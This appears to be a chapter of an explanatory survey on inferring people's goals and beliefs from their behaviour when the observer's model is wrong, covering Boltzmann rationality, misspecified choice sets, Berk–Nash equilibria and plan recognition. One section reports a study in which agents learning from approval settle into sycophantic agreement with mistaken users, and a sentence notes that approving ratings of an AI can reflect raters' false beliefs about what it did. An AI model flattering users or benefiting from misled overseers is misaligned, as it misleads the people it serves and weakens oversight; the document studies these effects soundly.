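Another observer allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give so much weight to immediate effort that tomorrow keeps looking like a better day to start. This observer never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care. The observer without this hypothesis infers that Alice's choices are very noisy, and nothing in its calculation indicates that the model is at fault.

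### Impossible observations and tests of fit

The clearest sign of a missing explanation is an observation that every hypothesis rules out. Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero, so the observer has to change the model. In Kautz's theory, one such observation is that the woman with the gun neither hunted nor robbed a bank.

This test misses every mismatch in which some listed goal allows the behaviour, even if that goal fits poorly. Mismatches are especially hard to detect with Boltzmann-rational models, because these give every option in the choice set a nonzero probability. The test can then detect only actions outside the assumed choice set, so no sequence of left and right turns will trigger it.

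A more sensitive test compares the data with what the leading hypothesis predicts, as the last column of the table does. It can't detect a missing goal that predicts the same behaviour as a listed one, or a difference that the observer doesn't measure. If the man turned left from Monday to Thursday and right every Friday, he would turn left 80 per cent of the time, as goal A predicts. Only a test of the order of his turns would reveal the pattern. A misfit could come from a wrong goal or from a wrong assumption about the man's options, beliefs or way of choosing.

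An observer who estimates β from the data can miss the misfit entirely. Suppose goal A's figure of 80 per cent comes from the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. With β = 0.61, the formula gives 70 per cent for the same goal. The observer concludes that the man wants noodles and chooses a little carelessly, and his rate of left turns will never be evidence against this. Only someone who knows how carefully people usually choose could recognise the low β as a warning sign.

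### Low apparent rationality as a warning

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use β as such a warning in a robot arm. The robot's model includes three features of a movement: its efficiency, its distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. The robot infers β together with the weight a person gives each feature. If the person cares about something else, the movement should look like a poor choice under any weights, and β should be low. The researchers fix the overall size of the weights to make values of β comparable.

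Twelve people guided the robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. When the researchers asked them to keep the arm away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right objective, with a high β, from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they asked people to keep it away from their own bodies, a feature missing from the robot's model, the posterior spread over all the objectives and favoured the lowest values of β.

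The method failed for some demonstrations with a different starting position. Several people who steered the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. The test therefore misses an unlisted goal when a listed one would produce similar behaviour, as in the left-turn example.

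Ordinary human imprecision can also affect the test. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. A single demonstration was therefore inconclusive, although all twelve together identified the right objective. β alone can't show whether someone is pursuing an unknown goal skilfully or a known one clumsily.

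Bobu and colleagues also studied corrections, in which a person pushes the robot's arm while it moves. The robot compares the push with the gentlest push that would have changed the features in its model by the same amount. A mostly sideways push that happens to lower the cup is an inefficient way to lower it, so it produces a low estimate of β. In recordings from twelve more people, the estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017).

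A final study, with twelve participants and four tasks, compared a robot that learned fully from every push with one that first estimated β. When people corrected a feature missing from the robot's model, the second robot's movement was significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001). When they corrected a feature in the model, the two robots did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). Participants' ratings of the robots differed significantly on unintended learning, but not on whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. Estimating β limits the damage from a missing objective but does not identify that objective.

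### "None of these" as a hypothesis

The robot that learns from corrections has an explicit hypothesis that none of the features in its model explains the push. The more probable this hypothesis is, the less the push changes the robot's objective, and at a probability of 1 the objective stays the same. To connect this probability with β, the researchers first collected pushes for which they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature. An observer of everyday behaviour usually has no such labelled examples.

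In the left-turn example, the observer could add a "none of these" hypothesis, under which the man turns left at some unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally probable. If all three hypotheses have equal priors, the posterior for goal A after 50 days is 60 per cent instead of 99.96 per cent, and almost all the rest is on "none of these". After 500 days, "none of these" is about 67,000 times as probable as A.

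The early protection that "none of these" gives depends on its prior. If that prior is 1 per cent, the observer still gives A a probability of 98.7 per cent after 50 days, although "none of these" leads by more than 1,000 to 1 after 500 days. If the man turned left 80 per cent of the time for some unlisted reason, "none of these" would remain less probable than a listed explanation however long the observer watched. Kautz's Error event also loses to a listed plan that happens to fit.

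An observer can also ask the actor. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot identifies which features a person's demonstrations conveyed poorly and discards what it had inferred about them. It then asks the person to choose between movements that differ on those features, and explains what to look at. In simulation, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few. The robot is given a set of candidate features, so it can detect that a person paid too little attention to one of them, but not that the set lacks a feature.

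### When the observer's actions shape the data

The observers so far have mostly just watched. A teacher or an assistant also acts, and its actions affect what it sees next. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) extends Berk's result to this case. The nearest hypothesis then depends on the observer's behaviour, because that behaviour determines which data the observer gets.

In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a learner's behaviour is the best available given its belief, and that belief includes only the hypotheses closest to the truth on the data this behaviour generates. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of such learners settles down, it settles into an equilibrium of this kind. They assume that at least one hypothesis gives every possible observation a positive probability, so the learner never observes something that all its hypotheses rule out.

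In one of their examples, an instructor praises or criticizes a student and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent, so the instructor's words have no effect. But she ignores regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good or bad performance to be followed by a more ordinary one. If she praises every above-average performance and criticizes the rest, the next one averages about 0.8 standard deviations worse after praise and 0.8 better after criticism. She concludes that praise does harm and criticism helps. This gives her a reason to criticize some good performances too, which changes the data behind both estimates.

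The same thing can happen with goals. Suppose a colleague decides after 50 days that the man wants noodles and starts booking him a table. If the man now turns left 80 per cent of the time out of politeness, goal A fits the new data perfectly, and continuing to measure how often he turns left won't count against it.

A learner may settle on one false belief rather than another by chance. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses a learner that repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. In some cases, the learner can end up in either of two self-confirming equilibria, each with a definite probability. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that in a Berk–Nash equilibrium only the outside analyst, not the players, considers that the model may be wrong.

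*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users who are mistaken. The observer is an agent that tries to learn which answers people approve of. It either agrees with a mistaken user or answers honestly, then learns whether the user liked the answer. It assumes that if agreement is approved with probability θ, honesty is approved with probability 1 − θ. No value of θ can describe people who usually approve of both.

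Suppose people approve of 60 per cent of agreeing answers and 80 per cent of honest ones. An agent with a correct model would choose honesty. But suppose the agent's model assumes that the two approval rates add up to 100 per cent, with θ as the rate for agreeing. An agent that always agrees sees 60 per cent approval, sets θ to 0.6 and expects people to approve of only 40 per cent of honest answers. It therefore keeps agreeing, and its data fit its model exactly. An agent that is always honest sets θ to 0.2 and stays honest. An agent that mixes the two will come to favour agreeing if it agrees more than 75 per cent of the time, and honesty if it agrees less often than that.

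Xu and colleagues tested language models from six families at 100 combinations of approval rates. In each run, a model answered 50 times and could see its ten most recent answers and the feedback on them. The models were reliably honest only when honesty received approval more than half the time and agreement received it less than half the time. When both usually received approval, results varied widely, and when both usually received disapproval, the models often switched between them. The theory predicts this pattern, but a model that simply repeated approved answers and switched after disapproval would produce a similar one. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the models hold the mistaken belief about approval.

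## Options the actor did not have or did not notice

In the left-turn example, the man's real goal was missing from the observer's list. An observer who lists every possible goal can still infer the wrong one by misjudging what else the actor could have done.

Suppose a shopper comes home with one of the two packs of peanuts that her local shop stocks. The other pack may have been sold out, she may not have noticed it, or she may have compared the two and rejected it. Her choice is evidence about her tastes only if she compared them. Her choice set contains only the packs she chose between, so it leaves out any that were sold out or that she didn't notice.

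*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) makes a similar distinction in economics between the feasible set, which contains every alternative open to a person, and the choice set, which may be smaller because of search costs, brand preferences or cognitive limits. If researchers can't observe the choice set, the basic argument for inferring preferences from choices fails. The distinction is a little blurred in practice because preferences can affect what people notice. Shoppers who care about price look harder for cheap packs, so a shopper's failure to notice one is weak evidence that she doesn't care much about price.

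Robots usually have to guess the choice set. Jeon and colleagues list the set a robot would have to assume for several kinds of feedback. For a spoken instruction, it is everything the person might have said, and for a push on the robot's arm, it is every push the person might have given. If the robot finds shoes lined up by the door, the set is every state in which people could have left the room.

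### The peanut example

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, opens with the example of a shopper buying peanuts. One pack is expensive and flashy, and the other is cheap and dull but contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it, but a robot watching her assumes she compared the two.

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses equally probable: she likes flashy packaging, or she has the opposite taste. Under each hypothesis, she values her preferred pack more by 2, after multiplying by β. If she compared both packs, the Boltzmann formula gives these probabilities for buying the flashy one:

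- If she likes flashy packaging: exp(2) / [exp(2) + exp(0)] = 7.39 / 8.39, or 88.1 per cent
- If she has the opposite taste: exp(0) / [exp(0) + exp(2)] = 1 / 8.39, or 11.9 per cent

The denominators are equal, so the ratio is exp(2), or about 7.4. One purchase raises the robot's confidence that she likes flashy packaging from 50 to 88 per cent. A second purchase brings the odds to exp(4), or about 55 to 1, and a third to about 403 to 1. If the robot knew that she saw only one pack, its confidence would stay at 50 per cent however often she bought it, just as the man's meal at the café was no evidence of his tastes while the noodle shop was shut.

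A more careful robot could start by assuming a 50 per cent chance that she never notices the dull pack. The odds that she likes flashy packaging would then peak at 1.75 to 1, after two flashy purchases. After ten in a row, the odds would be down to 1.28 to 1, and the robot would be 88 per cent sure that she never notices the dull pack. A shopper who compared both packs each time and liked the flashy one would have only a 28 per cent chance of picking it all ten times.

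### Five kinds of wrong choice set

Freedman, Shah and Dragan classify these errors by how the robot's assumed set of options differs from the person's real one, and by whether the best option across both sets, judged by the person's true reward function, was really open to the person. The robot's set may omit real options, add false ones, or do both. The classification leaves out cases where the person picks something outside the robot's set, because observing a choice the robot assumed was impossible reveals the error at once.

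They tested the classes in four simulated 20-by-20 grids whose squares contain varying amounts of lava. Each path starts in the top left corner and has up to 35 steps to reach a goal in the bottom right. The reward depends on the lava crossed, the time taken and whether the path reaches the goal. The robot knows the value of the goal but not how much the person cares about lava or time. A simulated person shows the robot the best path in their choice set, and the robot infers the reward function twice, once with the person's real choice set and once with a wrong one. The researchers drew the sets at random from all paths that are optimal under at least one reward function, and ran each class 24 times.

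They measured confidence by entropy, which is higher when a posterior is more spread out. A robot is overconfident if the wrong set gives a lower entropy than the real set would. Regret is the true reward the robot loses by acting on what it inferred from the wrong set instead of the real one. It is negative when the wrong set happens to lead to better behaviour.

| Class | Robot's assumed set | Best option | Usual effect on confidence | Mean regret |
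|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits real options | Open to the person | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds false options | Open to the person | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| A3 | Omits real options and adds false ones | Open to the person | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds false options | Not open to the person | Underconfident | 0.228 |
| B3 | Omits real options and adds false ones | Not open to the person | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

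There is no class B1, because a robot that adds no false options can't assume a better option than the person really had.

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to the robot's performance. The high mean for B3 comes from a few very bad runs, one of which had a regret of 24.7 and accounts for half the mean. The gap between the B3 and B2 means is about 1.4 standard errors, so 24 runs are too few to establish how much worse B3 is on average.

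### How an observer can infer the opposite of the truth

In class B3, the observer can omit the options the actor rejected and include better ones that the actor never had. The actor's choice may then be the worst option in the observer's set.

Suppose a shop sells the same peanuts in packs at $2, $4 and $6. A shopper who dislikes spending notices only the $4 and $6 packs, and buys the one at $4. An observer considers two equally probable hypotheses: each extra dollar lowers the value of a pack to her by 1, or raises it by 1, again after multiplying by β. The conclusion depends on which packs the observer thinks she compared:

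| Assumed choice set | Odds after the purchase |
|---|---|
| $4 and $6 (correct) | 7.4 to 1 that she dislikes spending |
| $2, $4 and $6 (class B2) | Even |
| $2 and $4 (class B3) | 7.4 to 1 that she likes spending |

Her rejection of the $6 pack is the only evidence of her taste, and the last observer doesn't know about it.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan show the same thing with lava. Their simulated person has two poor paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. A robot in class B2 assumes the person could have taken either of these paths or shorter ones that cross just as much lava. It correctly infers that the person dislikes lava, but wrongly infers that they like to take a long time. A robot in class B3 assumes a set of paths in which the person's is the longest and crosses the most lava, so it infers that the person wants longer paths and more lava.

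They point out that in class B2, the actor's choice can't be the worst in the observer's set if the actor had at least two options. The shopper who saw one pack of peanuts had only one. If she would have preferred the dull pack, her case belongs to B2, and the robot still infers the opposite of her taste. Even when the actor has two options, including the rejected one in the observer's set doesn't always lead to a correct inference. If the observer of the second shopper assumes packs at $1, $2, $4 and $6, it infers odds of 3.3 to 1 that she likes spending.

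### When the errors cancel

The average results for A1 and A2 are exactly equal in size and opposite in sign, and a theorem in the paper explains why. Suppose one person has choice set X and is watched by a robot that assumes Y, while another has choice set Y and is watched by a robot that assumes X. If both people would choose the same option, both robots see the same behaviour. Assuming Y is wrong in the first case but would be right in the second, so the regret has the same size in both cases but the opposite sign. If the two cases are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

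The theorem doesn't cover B2 or B3, because the people would not choose the same option if one had a better option that the other lacked. The two cases also aren't equally likely in practice, because the usual assumption that a person could have demonstrated any movement mostly causes mistakes in one direction. Averaging over many pairs of people and robots doesn't help a user whose robot makes the same mistake every day.

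### Assuming too many options or too few

Freedman, Shah and Dragan tentatively suggest giving the robot a large choice set. A large set makes B3 less likely, because the robot omits fewer real options. It also makes A2 more likely, and the average regret in A2 was slightly negative. But it can lead to B2 if an added option is better than every option the actor had.

A fifth grid shows the danger with a realistic human bias. The person considers only paths that end at the goal, because to people the word "goal" suggests an end point. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, so its set includes an extra path that avoids the lava altogether but doesn't end at the goal. When the person demonstrates a long path through lava, the robot wrongly assumes that they considered the lava-free path and rejected it. The extra option caused a regret of 0.666, almost three times the average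 for B2. A large set also makes the error harder to detect, because the person is less likely to do something the robot considers impossible.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend instead that a robot err on the side of assuming the person had too few options. They consider someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee, but can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. A robot that assumes the person could have kept the cup upright concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that if the person is perfectly rational, a robot that assumes they had too many options can become certain of a wrong reward function, while one that assumes they had too few at worst learns nothing.

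The two papers also reach different results on confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey find that assuming too many options makes a robot overconfident, both in their proof and in four simulated environments with people of varying rationality. In the grids, adding false options usually made the robot underconfident. Both effects are possible with a Boltzmann-rational actor, because an extra option lowers the probability of the actual choice under every hypothesis, but by different amounts. The extra pack of peanuts raised the robot's confidence from 50 to 88 per cent because it lowered that probability mainly under the opposite taste. The extra $2 pack lowered the observer's confidence from 88 to 50 per cent because it lowered the probability mainly under the leading hypothesis. This could explain the underconfidence in B2. The paper gives no reason for the underconfidence in A2, which is harder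 to explain because the person would have turned down every added option.

The robot still has to find the smaller set. Waiting for people to demonstrate their options takes too long, because people who choose well rarely demonstrate the worst ones. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, the robot has at most a 29 per cent chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations. Their robot instead generates alternatives that are similar to the demonstration or simpler to perform, for example by adding small errors or holding the joystick steady for longer. Most of these alternatives spill more coffee than the person did, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

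To test this, ten students taught a robot to carry coffee, stack a marker and drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, using controls that prevented them from demonstrating any of these tasks properly. A robot that assumed they had few options inferred their objectives more accurately than one that assumed they could demonstrate anything, and the students rated it significantly higher (p < 0.01). But the study included only people who couldn't do what they wanted. If a skilled user deliberately poured out most of the coffee, the robot might learn to keep it in the cup.

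### Evidence from real purchases

The grids are small, and their choice sets are mostly random. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, provide a test with real choices and known options. They gave each of 149 Yale students $25 and asked them to make 50 choices among goods from the university bookstore. Each screen showed a random selection from ten goods at random prices, and expensive goods were more likely to appear. Afterwards, each student received the good they had chosen on one randomly picked screen and kept the rest of the $25.

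The researchers then estimated the students' preferences with a model based on the Boltzmann formula. When they used the options each student had seen, an extra dollar on the price lowered a good's estimated value by 0.173. When they assumed that students had seen all ten goods every time, it lowered the value by only 0.054. Students often bought expensive goods because those were the ones on the screen, but under this assumption their purchases made them seem less concerned about price. Rarely shown goods also seemed unpopular. The estimated value of one of these was 0.368 above that of the reference good when the researchers used the real options, but 1.411 below it when they assumed all ten.

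Abaluck and Adams-Prassl could also recover much of the true price effect without knowing what had been on the screens. If people consider every good, a rise in the price of good A must affect sales of B as much as the same rise in the price of B affects sales of A. A difference between the two effects suggests that price influences which goods people consider. In models that allowed for this, the estimated price effect was 0.157 or 0.196, depending on the estimation method. The approach needs plenty of variation in prices and assumes that only limited consideration causes the difference.

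Abaluck and Adams-Prassl applied the same idea to Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance programme for older people. About 94 per cent of their sample kept the previous year's plan. An observer who assumes that everyone compared all the plans will conclude that those who stayed like their own plan or would find it very hard to switch. But people's decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to those of rival plans, which suggests that many hadn't looked at the rivals. This matters for a proposal to move people automatically into cheaper plans, with the right to switch back. If everyone compares all the plans, the policy achieves nothing, because people will switch back. Allowing for inattention, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimate large benefits from moving only those who would save at least $300, but negligible average benefits from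 moving everyone.

Allowing for unknown choice sets can also change which products appear most popular. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates what share of sales each of five brands would have if every buyer considered all of them. In one market, the brands ranked first and fourth swap places when the model no longer treats the choice sets as known. Unlike in the bookstore experiment, the buyers' real choice sets are unknown, so nobody can check which ranking is right.

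Other methods account for uncertainty about the actor's options. Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer start with a range of possible action sets instead of a single one. However, Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that comparisons between pairs of options can't in general separate what people prefer from what they failed to notice.

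People can also overlook a feature of an option they do consider. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends not to notice ice and so drives over it. They fitted a standard IRL model, which assumes the driver sees everything, to this behavior. They gave the model the true rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles. To fit the driving, they could add a liking for ice, make choices more random and change the discount factor. The simulated driver with the best fit drove more erratically than the original and sometimes missed the goal. It also largely avoided one of two icy patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often.

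## When actor and observer hold different beliefs

A driver who overlooks ice drives sensibly given what they believe about the road. To understand the driving, an observer who can see the ice has to keep the driver's beliefs separate from its own. Early programs that inferred plans from conversation were built on the assumption that actor and observer have identical beliefs about what actions require and achieve. Martha Pollack objected to this assumption in *A Model of Plan Inference* (1986).

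She quotes a rule from a program by James Allen. If the observer believes that the actor wants some condition to hold, it may infer that the actor wants to perform an action that requires this condition. The rule doesn't specify who believes that the action requires the condition. If only the observer believes this, the actor may have no such plan, and if the actor believes it, the observer needs a way to find that out. Allen's program used a single set of facts about actions as the beliefs of both actor and observer.

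### A plan as a set of beliefs and intentions

Planning programs treat a plan as a recipe, a list of actions that produces a result under stated conditions. Pollack argues that an observer should treat it as a state of mind. Suppose Pollack plans to phone the hospital to find out how her friend Kathy is feeling. If Kathy has already gone home, the call won't work, but Pollack still has the plan.

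On her account, someone who has a plan believes that they can perform each act in it, that the acts together will achieve the goal, and that each act contributes. They also intend to perform each act, to achieve the goal by performing them all, and for each act to contribute. If any of these beliefs is false, the plan is invalid, but it is still the actor's plan.

Her main example is a user of a computer mail system who wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to make the file readable only by faculty. The system has a command for this, but it won't keep Tom out, because he is the system manager and file permissions don't apply to the system manager. An observer who assumes that the user knows both facts can't explain the request.

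Pollack's observer looks for a belief that would explain it. The observer itself believes that restricting a file to a group keeps a person out if that person is outside the group and is not the system manager. It can ascribe this rule to the user, along with the false belief that Tom is not the system manager. It can also ascribe a simpler rule that lacks the condition about system managers. The most useful reply depends on which explanation is right:

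| What the user doesn't know | What the reply should add to the command |
|---|---|
| That Tom is the system manager | Tom is the system manager |
| That managers override permissions | Permissions don't apply to the system manager |
| Either fact | Both of the above |

All three users would ask the same question with the same goal. To choose between the explanations, the observer needs to know something more about the user, such as the fact that the user has met Tom in his role as manager. Pollack's observer ascribes a belief only if it has no reason to think the user believes the opposite.

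Removing one condition from a true rule systematically generates possible mistakes. Pollack adds that other inference rules could generate other variations or encode typical misconceptions. The observer can still explain only the kinds of mistake its rules cover, so it is limited to a closed list of errors, much as a plan library limits it to a closed list of plans.

### Ill-formed and incoherent plans

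Pollack calls a plan ill-formed if the observer thinks that the acts won't lead to the goal as the actor expects. The mail user's plan is ill-formed, but the observer can explain why the user expects it to work. If the observer can't find a belief that would explain the actor's expectation, Pollack calls the actor's query incoherent. Her example is someone who asks how to stand on their head because they want to talk to Kathy.

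The mail question can be incoherent too. If Tom were an ordinary faculty member, and the observer thought the user knew this, the observer could not explain why faculty-only access should keep him out. But whether a query is incoherent depends on the observer. Pollack notes that the question about standing on one's head would make sense if Kathy were hanging by her feet in gravity boots. An observer who knew about the boots would not find the question odd.

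Pollack built the theory into SPIRIT, a program that answers questions about computer mail. She describes it as a demonstration system with only a few key examples. SPIRIT shows that a computer can carry out the reasoning, but doesn't test how often it would be right about real users. The theory also assumes that the observer's beliefs are complete and correct, which Pollack considers reasonable for a question-answering system but not for more general conversation. For example, if Tom gave up the manager's job last week and the observer hasn't heard, the observer will wrongly correct a plan that works.

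### The belief–desire trade-off

The mail user states the goal, so the observer has to infer only the beliefs. Usually the observer has to infer both. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have wanted a book and thought the library was open. Or he may have been almost sure it was closed, but needed the book so badly that he went anyway.

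In the belief–desire trade-off, one act fits many pairs of belief and goal. Suppose the walk costs Harold 2, the book is worth v to him, and he thinks the library is open with probability p. The walk is then worth p × v − 2, which is 7 if he is 90 per cent sure and the book is worth 10, if he is 30 per cent sure and it is worth 30, or if he is 10 per cent sure and it is worth 90. The Boltzmann formula therefore gives the walk the same probability in all three cases. Seeing him set out a hundred times with the same belief would not change the relative odds of the three cases.

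An observer who assumes that Harold is 90 per cent sure, when he is only 10 per cent sure, can therefore estimate the book's value to him at a ninth of what it really is. An observer who assumes that Harold shares its knowledge sets p to zero. No value of the book can then explain his walk, so the observer has to attribute the walk to noise or another goal. Similarly, when someone who couldn't see everything an AI did gives it an approving rating, the rating may reflect a false belief about what happened.

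The setting can make some pairs more probable than others. Baker and colleagues point out that a desperate need for the book explains Harold's trip better if he turns up at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday. If he arrives after hours with a book due tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and want the night drop box.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

An observer can also narrow the range of pairs by modelling how people come to hold their beliefs. In the 2011 experiment, a student leaves his office to find lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit, but he can see only the nearer spot. In one animation he walks past the Korean truck and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck, and turns back to eat at the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and expected to find a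 Mexican truck behind the building, although none is there.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the inference for a single step as

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

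A percept is what the actor sees. Read from the end, the right-hand side starts with the observer's prior over the student's initial beliefs, his desires and where the trucks are. For each combination of beliefs and desires it considers, the observer works out what the student can see from where he stands, updates the student's beliefs by Bayes' rule, and uses the Boltzmann formula to calculate the probability of his next move. A combination remains plausible only if it explains both why he went to look and why he turned back.

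The researchers asked people to rate how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the hidden spot. In the 2011 analysis, which covers 16 people and 54 animations, the joint model's ratings correlated at 0.90 with people's ratings of desires and 0.76 with their ratings of beliefs. A model that assumed the student knew where every truck was reached only 0.67 and 0.11. The 2017 paper analyses 73 scenarios of the same design and adds other comparisons:

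| Model of the observer | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Infers beliefs and desires jointly | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the actor's beliefs are true | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Assumes walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only cues from the actor's motion | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The wrong assumption about beliefs also made the model's estimates of desires worse. The motion model did as well as the joint model on beliefs, but it needed ten weights fitted to people's ratings, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters. The joint model's success on desires came mainly from distinguishing seven broad types of scenario. Within a type, its predictions were almost unrelated to people's ratings of desires (partial correlation of 0.07).

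These correlations measure agreement with human observers. The student was an animated figure with no real beliefs or tastes, so the experiment can't show whether people's inferences are accurate. A program that reasons as people do could make the same mistakes they do.

Beliefs were harder to predict than desires in both analyses. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum suggest that actions often point directly at a goal, as when a thirsty woman reaches for a glass. Her movements show less directly what she believes is in the glass.

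### When the observer is wrong about the actor's beliefs

A joint inference still depends on the observer's assumptions about what the actor could see and believed beforehand. *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when those assumptions are wrong. The paper formalizes Pollack's distinction in terms of plans. A plan is ill-formed if it would achieve the goal according to the beliefs the observer ascribes to the actor, but not according to the observer's own. It is incoherent if it would fail according to both.

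Suppose Alice is taking a cake to a party but has the wrong address. An observer who knows about her mistake can see that her plan is ill-formed and redirect her as soon as she heads the wrong way. If the observer thinks she has the right address, her route will seem incoherent as a way of getting to the party.

Shvo and colleagues call the observer's beliefs about the actor adequate if they pick out exactly the plans that would achieve each listed goal according to the actor's real beliefs. They prove that an observer with adequate beliefs never finds a plan incoherent if the actor's real beliefs imply that it will achieve the goal. Incoherence is therefore a sign that the observer may have misjudged the actor's beliefs, though the actor may also be acting irrationally. They recommend that an assistant help with an ill-formed plan but question the actor about an incoherent one.

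The warning depends on the observer considering the right goal. In a simulated rescue, Eve needs help from Alice or Bob and heads for the place where she thinks Alice is. Alice has moved without Eve's knowledge, and Bob is watching. The researchers ran 20 versions of this problem, once with a Bob who knows that Eve hasn't heard about the move and once with a Bob who thinks she has. This is how often each Bob gave Eve's true goal the highest probability:

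| What Bob assumes | After 10% of Eve's actions | After 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Eve doesn't know that Alice moved | 90% | 100% |
| Eve knows that Alice moved | 10% | 15% |

Shvo and colleagues explain that Bob, who is mistaken, can infer that Eve is looking for him, because Alice's new location is in the opposite direction. Walking to Bob is a coherent plan, so he has no reason to question Eve.

Apart from this comparison, their experiments assume an omniscient observer. The program can also recognize goals that concern beliefs, as when Alice hides the cake in a bag so that her friend won't know about it. The observer then has to represent what Alice believes her friend believes, which can be slow to compute. On one set of small problems, one planner's average time rose from under 2 seconds with one level of nested belief to over 9 minutes with three, although another planner took less than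 half a second in both cases.

### Learning beliefs from known goals

An observer who knows the actor's goal can use behaviour to learn the actor's beliefs. In the second experiment of their 2017 study, Baker and colleagues told participants which food carts an actor preferred, but hid where the carts were. In one scenario, the actor passes a cart, goes far enough to see another, and returns to eat at the first. Participants inferred that the actor's favourite was at the second location but closed. The joint model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with participants' judgements across 19 scenarios.

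Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer the goals of users who are wrong about how a system responds to its controls. For example, a novice driver may turn too sharply on an icy road because they expect the car to handle as it would on a dry one. Reddy and colleagues first watch a user attempt tasks with known rewards, and look for beliefs about the system that would make the user's actions nearly optimal. They then use these beliefs to infer what the user wants in a new task.

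In their model, users choose by the Boltzmann formula, applied to the long-run value of each action:

Q(s, a) = expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′), with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state and R is the reward. γ is the discount factor, V is the value of continuing from the next state, and T gives the probability of each next state. Standard IRL uses the real T, while Reddy and colleagues use the T that the user believes is real.

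One training task is not enough to identify what the user believes each action does. If the user always has the same target, the observer can explain any action by supposing that the user thinks every action leads straight there. Several tasks with different targets help because the same beliefs have to explain the user's actions in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also try a prior that limits the believed effects of an action to effects that some action could really have.

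Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 49 squares with a simulated user who had mixed up the controls, so that pressing "left" might move the user down. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user understood the controls, learned the wrong rewards. The same algorithm learned accurate rewards when it used a model of the user's beliefs learned from other tasks. A method that tried to learn rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Reddy and colleagues connect this weaker result with a proof that behaviour alone is not enough to determine both a person's goals and their biases.

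### Beliefs about a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues simulated the grid user, including its beliefs. They also studied 12 real people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first. The program compared 100 random settings of the game's physics to find those under which people's unassisted play would have made most sense. The best explanation was that people played as though the game were slower and its forces, including gravity, weaker than they really were.

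The assistant then treated each key press as a request for the result the player would have expected in the slower game, and chose the action that came closest to producing that result in the real game. Players landed successfully far more often with this help (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed far less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

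This is good evidence that the assistant helped, but weaker evidence that it had correctly inferred the players' beliefs, because nobody knows what physics they had in mind. Someone who understands the game but reacts too slowly would also play as if it were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too demanding. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which could make landing easier whatever the player believed. Whether players misunderstand the physics or just struggle to keep up may not matter much for helping them land, but it would matter to a teacher deciding whether to explain gravity or slow the game down.

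### Beliefs distorted by memory

Reddy and colleagues assume that a user's beliefs about the system stay the same. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model actors whose beliefs change because they forget. Someone searching for a misplaced phone may check several unlikely places, and each check may be reasonable given what they remember.

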